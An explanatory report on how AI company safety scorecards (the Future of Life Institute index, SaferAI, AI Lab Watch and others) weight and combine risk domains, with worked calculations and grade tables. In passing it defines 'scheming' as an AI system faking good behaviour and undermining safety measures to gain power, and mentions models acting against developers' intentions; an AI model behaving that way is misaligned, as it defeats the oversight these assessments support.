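# Weighting risk domains into composite safety scores for AI companies

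## What a composite safety score is and how the current ones are built

A composite safety score is a single number or grade for how well an artificial intelligence (AI) company manages the risks of its systems. Outside assessors score the company in several areas, such as preparation for catastrophic risks, harm from current products, corporate governance and openness, and then combine those scores under a fixed rule. University and country rankings work in much the same way and share the weakness that few readers look at the combining rule, even though it affects who ranks highest.

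The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. FLI published its first index in November 2024 and its fourth in July 2026. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit based in France (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025), rates only the policy documents in which companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. AI Lab Watch (2025) is Zach Stein-Perlman's one-man project, last updated in September 2025. Academic groups have built indices on related subjects, especially transparency.

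Organizations build composite safety scores partly because the evidence is scattered. A company may describe its dangerous-capability tests in a technical report, its whistleblowing rules on a legal page and its views on regulation in testimony to a legislature. FLI wants to turn this evidence into a comparable picture that both specialists and general readers can use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's ratings, gives more specific reasons. If one company commits to a measure, its competitors can no longer claim that the measure is impractical. Companies also tend to respond to public assessment when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. And some readers need the information for their work, such as investors judging exposure to AI risks or officials in California, where SB-53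 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework.

None of this strictly requires an overall score. A regulator who wants to know whether a company has an independent audit would do better to look at the audit score alone. The overall score is useful to people who will never read the appendix, and it reaches them through news coverage. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered FLI's July edition, which is more than a hundred pages long, by reporting a C+ for Anthropic, a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth, and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh.

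In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a new version of his scorecard but told readers that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and that a more cautious design would discard real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers start exploring what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread replied. The answer depends on how the assessors turned evidence into a number, which each scorecard does differently.

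### Domains, indicators and weights

A *domain* is a broad area, such as governance or current harms, that assessors score separately. SaferAI calls its domains "dimensions" and AI Lab Watch calls them "categories". An *indicator*, called a "criterion" in some scorecards, is a single item of evidence or practice within a domain, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. The *composite score* is the single number or grade that assessors compute from the domain scores.

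A *weight* is the share that a domain has in the composite. More precisely, the share that a scorecard states is the *nominal* weight, since a domain's share on paper can differ from its real influence on the ranking. The usual way to combine domains is the weighted mean:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the company's score in domain i, wᵢ is the weight of that domain, and the weights sum to 1. If every domain has the same weight, the formula gives the ordinary average.

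The choice of weights can change which company scores higher, even if neither company changes what it does. In an invented example with two domains scored from 0 to 100, Company A has 80 for governance and 40 for current harms, and Company B has 55 and 65. With equal weights, A's composite score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60, and B's is 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 65 = 60. If the assessors think governance matters more and weight it at 0.7 and current harms at 0.3, A's score rises to 68 and B's falls to 58. If they swap those weights, A's score is 52 and B's is 62.

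In the example, A's 40 for current harms is poor, but A still wins comfortably under the weights that favour governance, because its 80 makes up for the 40. A rule that lets a high score in one domain offset a low one in another is called *compensatory aggregation*. The forum post *Weighted Factor Models* objects to the ordinary weighted average because high values in other factors can hide even a zero, and it recommends a different kind of mean. This objection clearly matters for safety scores, but whether it should decide the choice of mean depends on what the domains measure.

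Scorecards usually apply the formula more than once, first combining indicators into domain scores, sometimes through an intermediate layer, and then combining the domain scores into the composite. An indicator's weight in the composite is the product of the weights at each level. If a domain counts for a quarter of the composite and an indicator for a tenth of the domain, the indicator counts for 2.5% of the composite. A scorecard can therefore weight its domains equally but its indicators very unequally. FLI weights its domains equally and sets no fixed weights within them.

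### The Future of Life Institute's index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index covers nine companies. FLI chose them mainly for the capability of their models, as ranked on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition in recognition of its continued investment.

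The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the testing that companies have actually carried out on their flagship models, from trials of dangerous capabilities to rewards for outsiders who report flaws.
- Current Harms (nine) combines results on safety benchmarks with watermarking, user privacy and protection against tampering. FLI added two indicators to it this year, one on serious incidents and one on military use.
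- Safety Frameworks (four) judges companies' published policies for managing frontier risks.
- Existential Safety (four) is about strategy, internal controls and research for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance & Accountability (four) looks at a company's legal structure and at its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) runs from the publication of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, to lobbying on AI safety laws.

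FLI's staff gather the evidence. For this edition, they searched public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it; the other four did not, xAI for the first time. The staff then sort the evidence into grading sheets, one set per domain, and pass these to a panel of seven outside experts. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

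The expert reviewers then grade only the domains that fit their expertise, giving each company a single letter from A to F in each domain. They judge companies against an absolute standard, not against each other. No formula converts the indicators into a grade. FLI deliberately sets no fixed weights within a domain, so that reviewers can emphasize what they consider most critical, and it keeps their individual grades confidential.

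A single letter grade has to cover both strengths and weaknesses. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), credited Meta with a fairly comprehensive framework and the only outcome-based thresholds of any company. The same passage faulted Meta for setting the trigger for safeguards too high and for leaving it unclear who makes decisions. Two reviewers with this same evidence might reasonably give a C and a D because they weighted the good threshold and the bad trigger differently, and neither would have written those weights down.

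FLI then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for one sixth (16.7%) of the composite score, regardless of how many indicators it has or how many reviewers graded it. If a reviewer weighted all indicators in a domain equally, one indicator in Existential Safety would count for about 4.2% of the composite and one in Information Sharing for about 1.7%. A single reviewer's grade would count for 5.6% of the composite in a domain with three graders and 2.4% in a domain with all seven.

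These are the grades that came out in July 2026, with the number of indicators after each domain:

| Company | Risk Assessment (6) | Current Harms (9) | Safety Frameworks (4) | Existential Safety (4) | Governance & Accountability (4) | Information Sharing (10) | Overall score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
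| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists values only for whole letters, although its table of grades includes pluses and minuses. Existential Safety is the weakest domain across the industry. According to the index's text, no company exceeds C- there, but the best grade in the table is D+.

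Averaging the letter grades does not reproduce the overall scores FLI published. Anthropic's six grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The average is below the published score for all nine companies, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai).

FLI seems to round scores down to a letter grade. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its grade is a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+, but its grade is a C. If domain grades work the same way, a company's actual domain score can lie anywhere from the value of its letter up to the value of the next one. With equal weights, Anthropic's composite would then have to fall between 2.55 and 2.90, and Z.ai's between 0.57 and 1.07. The published scores of all nine companies fall inside their ranges (own calculation from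 the printed letters), so the table is consistent with the equal weighting that FLI describes, although the ranges are too wide to confirm it.

Letter grades hide differences in the underlying scores that can affect rankings. Three companies have a C+ for Risk Assessment, yet FLI names OpenAI as the leader in that domain, which it can only do from figures finer than the letters. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are higher in the sixth, governance, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87. This need not be a mistake. A letter can conceal a difference of almost 0.4 points, and an F almost 0.7, so Z.ai may have scored higher within the same letter grades. Any recalculation from the published letters therefore has an error of this size built in and cannot reliably rank companies this close together.

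### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI uses much less evidence but examines it in far more detail. It assesses frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish these frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues assess the twelve that did. In its first round, in 2024, SaferAI also gave credit for research papers and the reports that accompany new models. It dropped these partly because large companies publish far more than small ones, and partly because a paper may describe something that a company did once and never committed to doing again.

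The researchers divided good practice into 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, and each company gets one of seven scores for it: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the two ends because the researchers thought it more important to distinguish no mention from a bare mention than to make fine distinctions in the middle. Lindström's question therefore has an answer in this case. A 50% means that a framework addresses the point with decent information and a structured approach but leaves important gaps. A phrase such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than "we will".

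One researcher first scored three of the four dimensions, and a second scored the fourth. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent between companies. With 12 frameworks and 65 criteria, there are 780 judgements, and the paper gives a score, quotations and reasoning for each. Readers can therefore see exactly where they disagree with a judgement, which is not possible with the letter grades from FLI's reviewers.

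The criteria are grouped into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the overall score: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Below that level the weights vary widely, because the researchers set them by how important they thought each criterion was. In the July 2025 round, for example, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), which reproduces SaferAI's scoring, gives the classification of known risks 40% of its dimension. Half of that goes to the criterion on covering the risks in the literature, which therefore counts for 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5%, of the overall score. On the same sheet, the criterion on whether outside testers have the right expertise to spot new hazards counts for about 0.5% (own calculation).

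The companion sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), uses weights simple enough for a worked example. Decision-making has four criteria, weighted 25% each. Anthropic scored 25% for naming a responsible person for every key risk, 0% for a management risk committee, and 75% each for its go/no-go rules and its procedures for escalating incidents. The average is 43.75%, which the sheet rounds to 44%. Decision-making makes up a quarter of the risk governance score, which makes up a quarter of the overall score. If Anthropic had scored 100% instead of 0% for a risk committee, its overall score would have risen by about 1.6 percentage points.

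SaferAI makes one exception to weighted averaging. When a company can reach the same goal in different ways, such as by testing thoroughly itself or commissioning others to do so, SaferAI sometimes uses only the higher score, so the company does not lose points for the option it did not choose.

The later assessment of all twelve frameworks came out as follows:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
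|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
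| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

This table is easier to check than FLI's. The plain average of the four dimensions, rounded to a whole percentage, matches every company's overall score (own calculation). Rounding can shift such an average by at most half a point, so a recalculation from these figures is quite reliable, except where companies' scores are as close as those of Meta and Google DeepMind.

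Stelling and colleagues also calculate the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve has for each criterion. This "peer ceiling" helps in interpreting the low scores, because it distinguishes what no company has achieved from what some have achieved and most have not copied. The paper gives two values for it, 54% in the abstract and 51% in the results. The discrepancy comes from one dimension, risk analysis and evaluation, whose ceiling is 39% in one table and 28% in another. The 28% figure matches OpenAI's own score in that dimension. Both overall values are close to three times the median company's score.

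Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The company released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. In its latest report, FLI urges Anthropic to reverse what FLI calls a "walk-back" on pause commitments in the new version. According to FLI, SaferAI had updated its ratings as of July 2026, so the table records the method and the frameworks at the time of the assessment and should not be read as the current ranking. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, as disclosed in a footnote to the paper.

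A more basic limit is that the criteria test only whether a commitment is on paper. A company could score well with a danger threshold set far too high to be useful, or while ignoring its own framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the accompanying report it had promised in its framework. Conversely, a company with careful habits but a thin policy document will look worse than it is.

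SaferAI's ratings are not fully independent of FLI's index. FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although FLI's own reviewers do the grading. If the two organisations reach similar views of a company's framework, they are relying on much the same evidence.

### AI Lab Watch and two academic indices

FLI and SaferAI both treat their top-level areas as equals. Stein-Perlman did not. On AI Lab Watch he gave seven categories weights between 6% and 27%, and published them next to the scores. This is how the scorecard stood on 13 July 2025:

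| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
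| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

"Scheming" means that an AI system fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting a model's code and weights (the numbers it learns in training, not the weights in a score) against the most capable attackers. Stein-Perlman's categories suggest a concern with existential catastrophe, and they barely cover everyday harms.

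Because the weights are public, anyone can recompute the scores. Anthropic gets 0.27 × 44 = 11.9 points from risk assessment and 0.14 × 68 = 9.5 from safety research. The other five categories add 6.1, for a total of 27.5, against a published 27%. The same calculation gives the published figure for every other company except DeepSeek, where it yields 1.5 instead of 1, a difference that rounding in the category scores could explain. Much of Anthropic's lead over the other companies comes from risk assessment and safety research, while scheming, the second-heaviest category, contributes 0.6 points to its score.

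Stein-Perlman called the weights and scores "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers. He described the weights as reflecting both how important a category is for safety at present and how much signal its criteria provide. A category can therefore have a low weight because it matters little, or because it matters a great deal but outsiders can see almost nothing of it, and readers cannot tell which from the percentage alone. One argument for combining the two factors is that giving a heavy weight to something barely measurable would add noise to the overall score. Still, a reader who takes the 12% weight for extreme security as a measure of how much security matters may well be misreading it.

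Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose third edition appeared in December 2025, covers only openness and has no separate weighting step. A company's score is the number of points it earns on 100 indicators worth one point each. The people who choose the indicators still set the weights, because a subject divided into more indicators counts for more. If 40 of the 100 indicators concerned a model's training data, for example, training data would make up 40% of the total.

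The other academic example is a 2026 pluralism index for AI producers, which gives equal weight to four pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. It is unusual in how it handles missing evidence. When the assessors cannot find out whether a company does something, they record the answer as unknown and then report two scores. One is a lower bound based on the evidence they have, and the other uses only the known items and comes with a figure for how much of the index those items cover. FLI's designers handle the same problem by favouring indicators for which outsiders can find meaningful evidence, so FLI's index has no indicator for what companies spend on securing their models' weights, which they rarely disclose.

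### Who holds the weights

All three safety scorecards combine their domain scores by an arithmetic mean, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one. They differ in who decides how much each piece of evidence counts and how much of that decision readers can inspect. All three publish their domain weights. Within domains, SaferAI publishes its weights for all 65 criteria, while FLI's seven reviewers each apply their own unstated weights. Outsiders therefore can't test FLI's results against other indicator weights, but the reviewers can give more weight to whatever they find most serious in a particular company's record.

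| Scorecard | Who weights the indicators | Weights of the domains | Are the weights public? | Rule that combines the domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Each reviewer, at his or her discretion | Equal, one sixth each | For domains yes, for indicators no | Mean of six domain scores |
| SaferAI, twelve frameworks | SaferAI's researchers | Equal, one quarter each | Yes, at both levels | Mean of four dimension scores |
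| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stein-Perlman | Unequal, from 6% to 27% | Yes, for the seven categories | Weighted mean |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Stanford's team, one point per indicator | Implicit in the number of indicators | Yes, by counting the indicators | Sum of points |
| Pluralism index, 2026 | Its designers | Equal, one quarter each | Yes | Equal shares for four pillars |

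## Choosing the domains and the scales

Assessors who weight every domain equally have still made much of the choice of weights, because they have already decided how many domains to have, what to put in each and what scale to score them on.

### Weights that come from counting

Each domain in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index makes up one sixth of the composite. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, an indicator in a domain of four would count two and a half times as much as one in a domain of ten. The last column of the table shows the weight each domain would have if FLI weighted all 37 indicators equally (own calculation).

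| Domain | Indicators | Share of the composite | Share of one indicator | Share if all 37 counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 16% |
| Current Harms | 9 | 16.7% | 1.9% | 24% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | 16.7% | 4.2% | 11% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 16.7% | 1.7% | 27% |

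Information Sharing and Current Harms together make up a third of the composite. If all the indicators were pooled and weighted equally, their share would rise to just over half, though nobody had argued that openness or present-day harm should count for more. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance*, which scores countries on the United Nations' development goals, calls a share that comes from the number of indicators an "embedded weight". The environment makes up 34% of its result because 57 of its 166 indicators are environmental. The paper defends equal weights partly by arguing that unequal ones risk introducing subjective bias, but as with Stanford's transparency index, choosing the indicators already sets the weights.

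Both methods favour some topics over others. Pooling favours topics that are easy to split into many indicators, and yes-or-no facts are the easiest to split. Half of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern voluntary cooperation, such as whether a company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and one of them is whether it answered FLI's own survey. Weighting domains equally favours topics in domains with few indicators. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, so with equal weights inside the domain, whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the composite, against 2.8% for the indicator on dangerous-capability tests. It's unlikely that anyone would choose these proportions on purpose. FLI's reviewers are free to ignore them, but readers can't see whether they did.

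Moving a boundary between domains changes the weights too. FLI could reasonably merge Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, since both concern plans for extreme risks. That would leave five domains worth 20% each, and the eight indicators in the merged domain would fall from a third of the composite to a fifth. FLI could just as reasonably split Current Harms into benchmark results and everything else, which would make seven domains and raise the weight of current harms from 17% to 29%.

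### Counting the same thing twice

Three of FLI's domains cover preparation for catastrophic risk: Risk Assessment covers testing, Safety Frameworks covers written policy, and Existential Safety covers strategy and research. Together, they make up half of the composite. Information Sharing adds a little more weight to catastrophic risk, because one of its indicators is whether a company's leaders speak publicly about extreme risks.

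A single act can raise a company's grades in two domains. Four of the nine companies have no safety framework, but according to the Future of Life Institute, they received some credit in the safety frameworks domain for signing relevant safety commitments. Signing voluntary commitments also earns credit in Information Sharing.

Disclosure is even harder to confine to one domain. One indicator in Risk Assessment covers how openly companies describe their methods for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities, and one in governance covers whether the whistleblowing policy is public. Even in Current Harms, which is supposed to cover results, reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with "transparent disclosure" of its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. FLI acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A secretive company will therefore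 lose points in nearly every domain, and openness must account for well over the 16.7% of the composite assigned to Information Sharing.

Overlap can also be deliberate. A company that writes a good policy and then ignores it should score well in Safety Frameworks and badly in Risk Assessment, which FLI limits to assessments that companies have carried out, and readers learn something from the difference. An assessor who thinks catastrophic risk matters most may also be happy for it to make up half of the composite. That's a legitimate view, but it would be better to state it as a weight than to let it result from the choice of domains. Assessors can check by adding up the weight of everything in the scorecard that concerns one topic and asking whether they would defend that percentage in public.

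Domains can overlap without sharing any indicators, because companies that do well in one tend to do well in another. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show how this affects a composite score with the example of a university dean who rates her staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted one third. All three scores vary equally. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and publications correlate with neither. Influence is measured by the squared correlation between each score and the total, which is 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for publications. Teaching and administration have more influence because staff who are good at one are usually good at the other, and so score well on two thirds of the total.

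In FLI's July 2026 grades, every pair of domains has a correlation of at least 0.60, the figure for Risk Assessment and Current Harms. Without Current Harms, no pair is below 0.85 (own calculation from the printed letter grades). These correlations don't prove double counting, because careful companies may be careful about everything, and a reviewer who grades several domains may carry an impression from one to the next. Nine companies is also a very small sample. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) advises against multivariate analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, and FLI has four times as many indicators as companies.

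Weights have less effect on a composite when the domains are strongly correlated. The United Nations' Human Development Index for 2009 had four strongly correlated indicators, with weights from 11% to 33%. Paruolo and colleagues found that the indicators had roughly equal influence on the result despite their different weights, and called weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". Weights probably also make little difference to the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, which is large in every domain, but they do matter for companies whose composites are a few hundredths of a point apart.

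### What a scorecard leaves out

Leaving a domain out has the same effect on the composite as giving it a weight of zero, but the omission is harder to notice because no zero appears in the table.

The most serious omission from the Future of Life Institute's index is probably the security of model weights, which a thief could use to run a company's model without its safeguards. Companies themselves treat this security as central, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its original 2024 study that every policy it examined included a commitment to secure the weights. The institute also calls this a critical practice, but because companies disclose so little about it, the index looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company could test very carefully whether its model can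 break into other people's computers and still keep the model itself on a badly protected server.

In the Safety Frameworks domain, reviewers credited Google DeepMind for tying its plans to security levels based on work by RAND, a research organisation. FLI's index therefore indirectly gives an unknown amount of weight to a company's security plans, but none to whether the security works.

AI Lab Watch takes the opposite approach and gives security its own category, worth 12% of the total. The standard is very high, as Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare to withstand even the most capable attackers by the time AI massively speeds up research. Five of the seven companies scored 0%, and none scored above 5%. Every company lost more than 11 of the 100 available points in this category, but the best and worst differed by only 0.6 points (own calculation). Because the scorecard relies on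 public information, a 0% could mean either that a company has poor security or that it says nothing about its security.

An assessor who accepted a lower standard could use some public evidence. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now say their most powerful models might substantially help extremists to make biological weapons. The companies also claim that their security would keep such people from stealing the model weights. An assessor could score whether a company says which attackers it can keep out and whether anyone outside the company has checked that claim. This wouldn't fully measure how strong a company's security is, but it would be better than giving security a weight of zero.

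FLI also acknowledges that Current Harms leaves out much of what people worry about in AI products, including the concentration of power and effects on education and the environment. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI warns too that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. These warnings are in a section on limitations, so someone who sees only the grades will miss them.

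### Adding an indicator

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index had seven indicators in Current Harms. FLI has since added the two on safety incidents and military use, but the domain still makes up one sixth of the composite, so the older indicators now carry less weight. If all indicators in the domain had equal weight, each of the original seven would fall from 2.4% of the composite to 1.9%, and the four safety benchmarks together would fall from 57% of the domain to 44% (own calculation).

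Keeping the domain weights fixed at least confines the dilution to one domain. If FLI had pooled all its indicators, the same two additions would have raised Current Harms from 20% of the composite to 24% and slightly reduced every other domain's share. A critic could then increase the weight on a topic such as whistleblowing just by proposing more questions about it.

The reviewers' actual weighting was less regular than this arithmetic. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), documented harms lowered the grades of companies that had done well on benchmarks, so incidents may well have counted for more than a ninth of the domain. Military use seems to have counted unevenly. Reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, although FLI describes several other companies as pursuing defence work. With discretionary weights, a new indicator can count substantially for one company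 and hardly at all for another.

Adding indicators also makes grades harder to compare over time. Meta's grade for Current Harms fell from D+ in December to D- in July, while Alibaba Cloud's rose from D+ to C-. The new indicators, new evidence, new models and a change of reviewers may each have contributed to either change. In the first edition after the indicators change, FLI could separate their effect from the others by asking reviewers for a second grade based only on the old indicators.

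### Putting scores on the same scale

Assessors must convert scores to the same units before averaging them. Statisticians call this *normalisation*, and the OECD describes nine ways of doing it. Safety scorecards mostly use absolute scales, where a company's score depends on what it did and not on how its competitors performed. SaferAI's percentages are absolute because each step on the scale has a written description.

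FLI's letters are also absolute, but converting them to points requires another judgement. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, while D- and F are 0.7 apart. A company that improves from F to D- therefore gains about twice as much as one that improves from D- to D. This matters because 18 of the 54 domain grades in July 2026 were Fs.

Relative scales work differently. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score in the group and divides by the range, so that the worst company gets 0 and the best gets 100:

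min-max score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A z-score says how many standard deviations a company is above or below the group's average, where the standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores vary:

z = (score − average) / standard deviation

Either conversion can change the order of companies under fixed weights. In this invented example, governance and existential safety each count for half:

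| | Governance | Existential safety | Average of percentages | Average after min-max | Average of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80% | 10% | **45** | 75 | 0.53 |
| Company B | 60% | 20% | 40 | **83** | **0.75** |
| Company C | 20% | 0% | 10 | 0 | −1.28 |

On the original percentages, A beats B by five points. After min-max scaling, A has 100 for governance and 50 for existential safety, while B has 67 and 100, so B wins. The weights are still 50:50, but the scaling divided the governance scores by a range of 60 points and the existential safety scores by a range of 20, so one original point of existential safety now makes up for three points of governance instead of one. Z-scores have nearly the same effect here. Letter grades would instead help A if everything below 25% counted as an F, because A and B would both get 0 for existential safety.

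The case against relative scales is strong for a safety score, because readers want to know whether a company's precautions are adequate, and the best company in a poor group may still fall far short. Min-max scaling gives Company B full marks for existential safety, although the assessors gave it 20 out of 100. On FLI's July grades, the same method would turn the D+ that Anthropic and OpenAI received into 100%.

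Relative scores also depend on which other companies are in the group. If Company C dropped out of the example, A and B would tie at 50 after min-max scaling, though neither had changed anything. When FLI added Mistral in 2026, z-scores would have changed for all the other companies. Paruolo and colleagues also point out that editions of an index are harder to compare if the average and standard deviation change between them.

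### How much a domain really counts

A drawback of absolute scales is that a domain nearly every company fails lowers all the scores but does little to distinguish the companies.

FLI's Existential Safety domain affects the level of the composite scores more than the differences between them. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies have an F. The widest gap is 1.3 points, which adds only 0.22 points to the difference between two composites. Grades in Governance & Accountability run from B to F, a gap of 3.0 points, so that domain can add 0.50. Even allowing for the range of scores each letter could cover, Existential Safety can add at most 0.28 points, while the widest gap in governance adds at least 0.38 (own calculation, assuming that FLI rounds down). Without Existential Safety, the average composite calculated from the letters would rise from 1.08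 to 1.21.

The *effective weight* of a domain measures how much it contributes to the differences between companies. Paruolo and colleagues trace the idea to work on psychological testing in the late 1960s. In the notation of the weighted mean, where S is the composite, the formula is:

effective weight of domain i = cov(wᵢxᵢ, S) / var(S)

The variance, var(S), measures how widely the composites vary. The covariance, cov(wᵢxᵢ, S), measures how far the points from one domain rise and fall together with the composite. The effective weights of all the domains add up to 100%. They depend on the nominal weights, on how much the scores in each domain vary and on how the domains correlate. These are the figures for FLI's nine companies, calculated from the printed letters:

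| Domain | Best grade | Worst grade | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance & Accountability | B | F | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Risk Assessment | C+ | F | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| Information Sharing | B+ | D- | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | F | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Current Harms | B- | F | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| Existential Safety | D+ | F | 16.7% | 10.7% |

Since a letter grade covers a range of scores, the effective weights could be off by several percentage points. But governance seems to contribute nearly twice as much as existential safety to the differences between the companies' scores, even though FLI weights the two domains equally.

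Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure, partly because effective weights can be negative and so are awkward to read as shares. Their measure is how much the composite's variation would shrink, on average, if every company had the same score in one domain. When the relationship is linear, this is the squared correlation from the dean's example. By that measure, Existential Safety looks influential, at 0.90, well ahead of Current Harms at 0.67 (own calculation). The two results are compatible because the companies that do best in Existential Safety also do best elsewhere. One could therefore predict the composite quite well from that grade alone, even though it supplies few of the points that separate the companies.

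The gap between nominal and effective weights is much larger on AI Lab Watch. Scheming risk prevention has 21% of the nominal weight, but every company scored between 2% and 8% for it, so its effective weight is only about 2%. Security has a nominal weight of 12% and an effective weight of about 2%. Risk assessment rises from 27% to 47%, and safety research from 14% to 31% (own calculation; rounding could shift the larger figures by a few points). These two categories hold 41% of the nominal weight but account for nearly four fifths of the differences between companies. Stein-Perlman's weights may fairly reflect his priorities, but they do little to explain why Anthropic is ahead of Meta.

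Adjusting the weights may not solve the problem. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) examines an index of how 58 countries govern their oil, gas and mining industries. The index's designers gave reporting practices a weight of 40% and three other components 20% each. Reporting had only 30% of the influence, barely more than the 28% for safeguards and quality controls, because the two were so closely correlated. The researchers searched for weights that would give reporting twice the influence of each other component, but the solution they found gave safeguards a negative weight, so better safeguards would have lowered a country's score.

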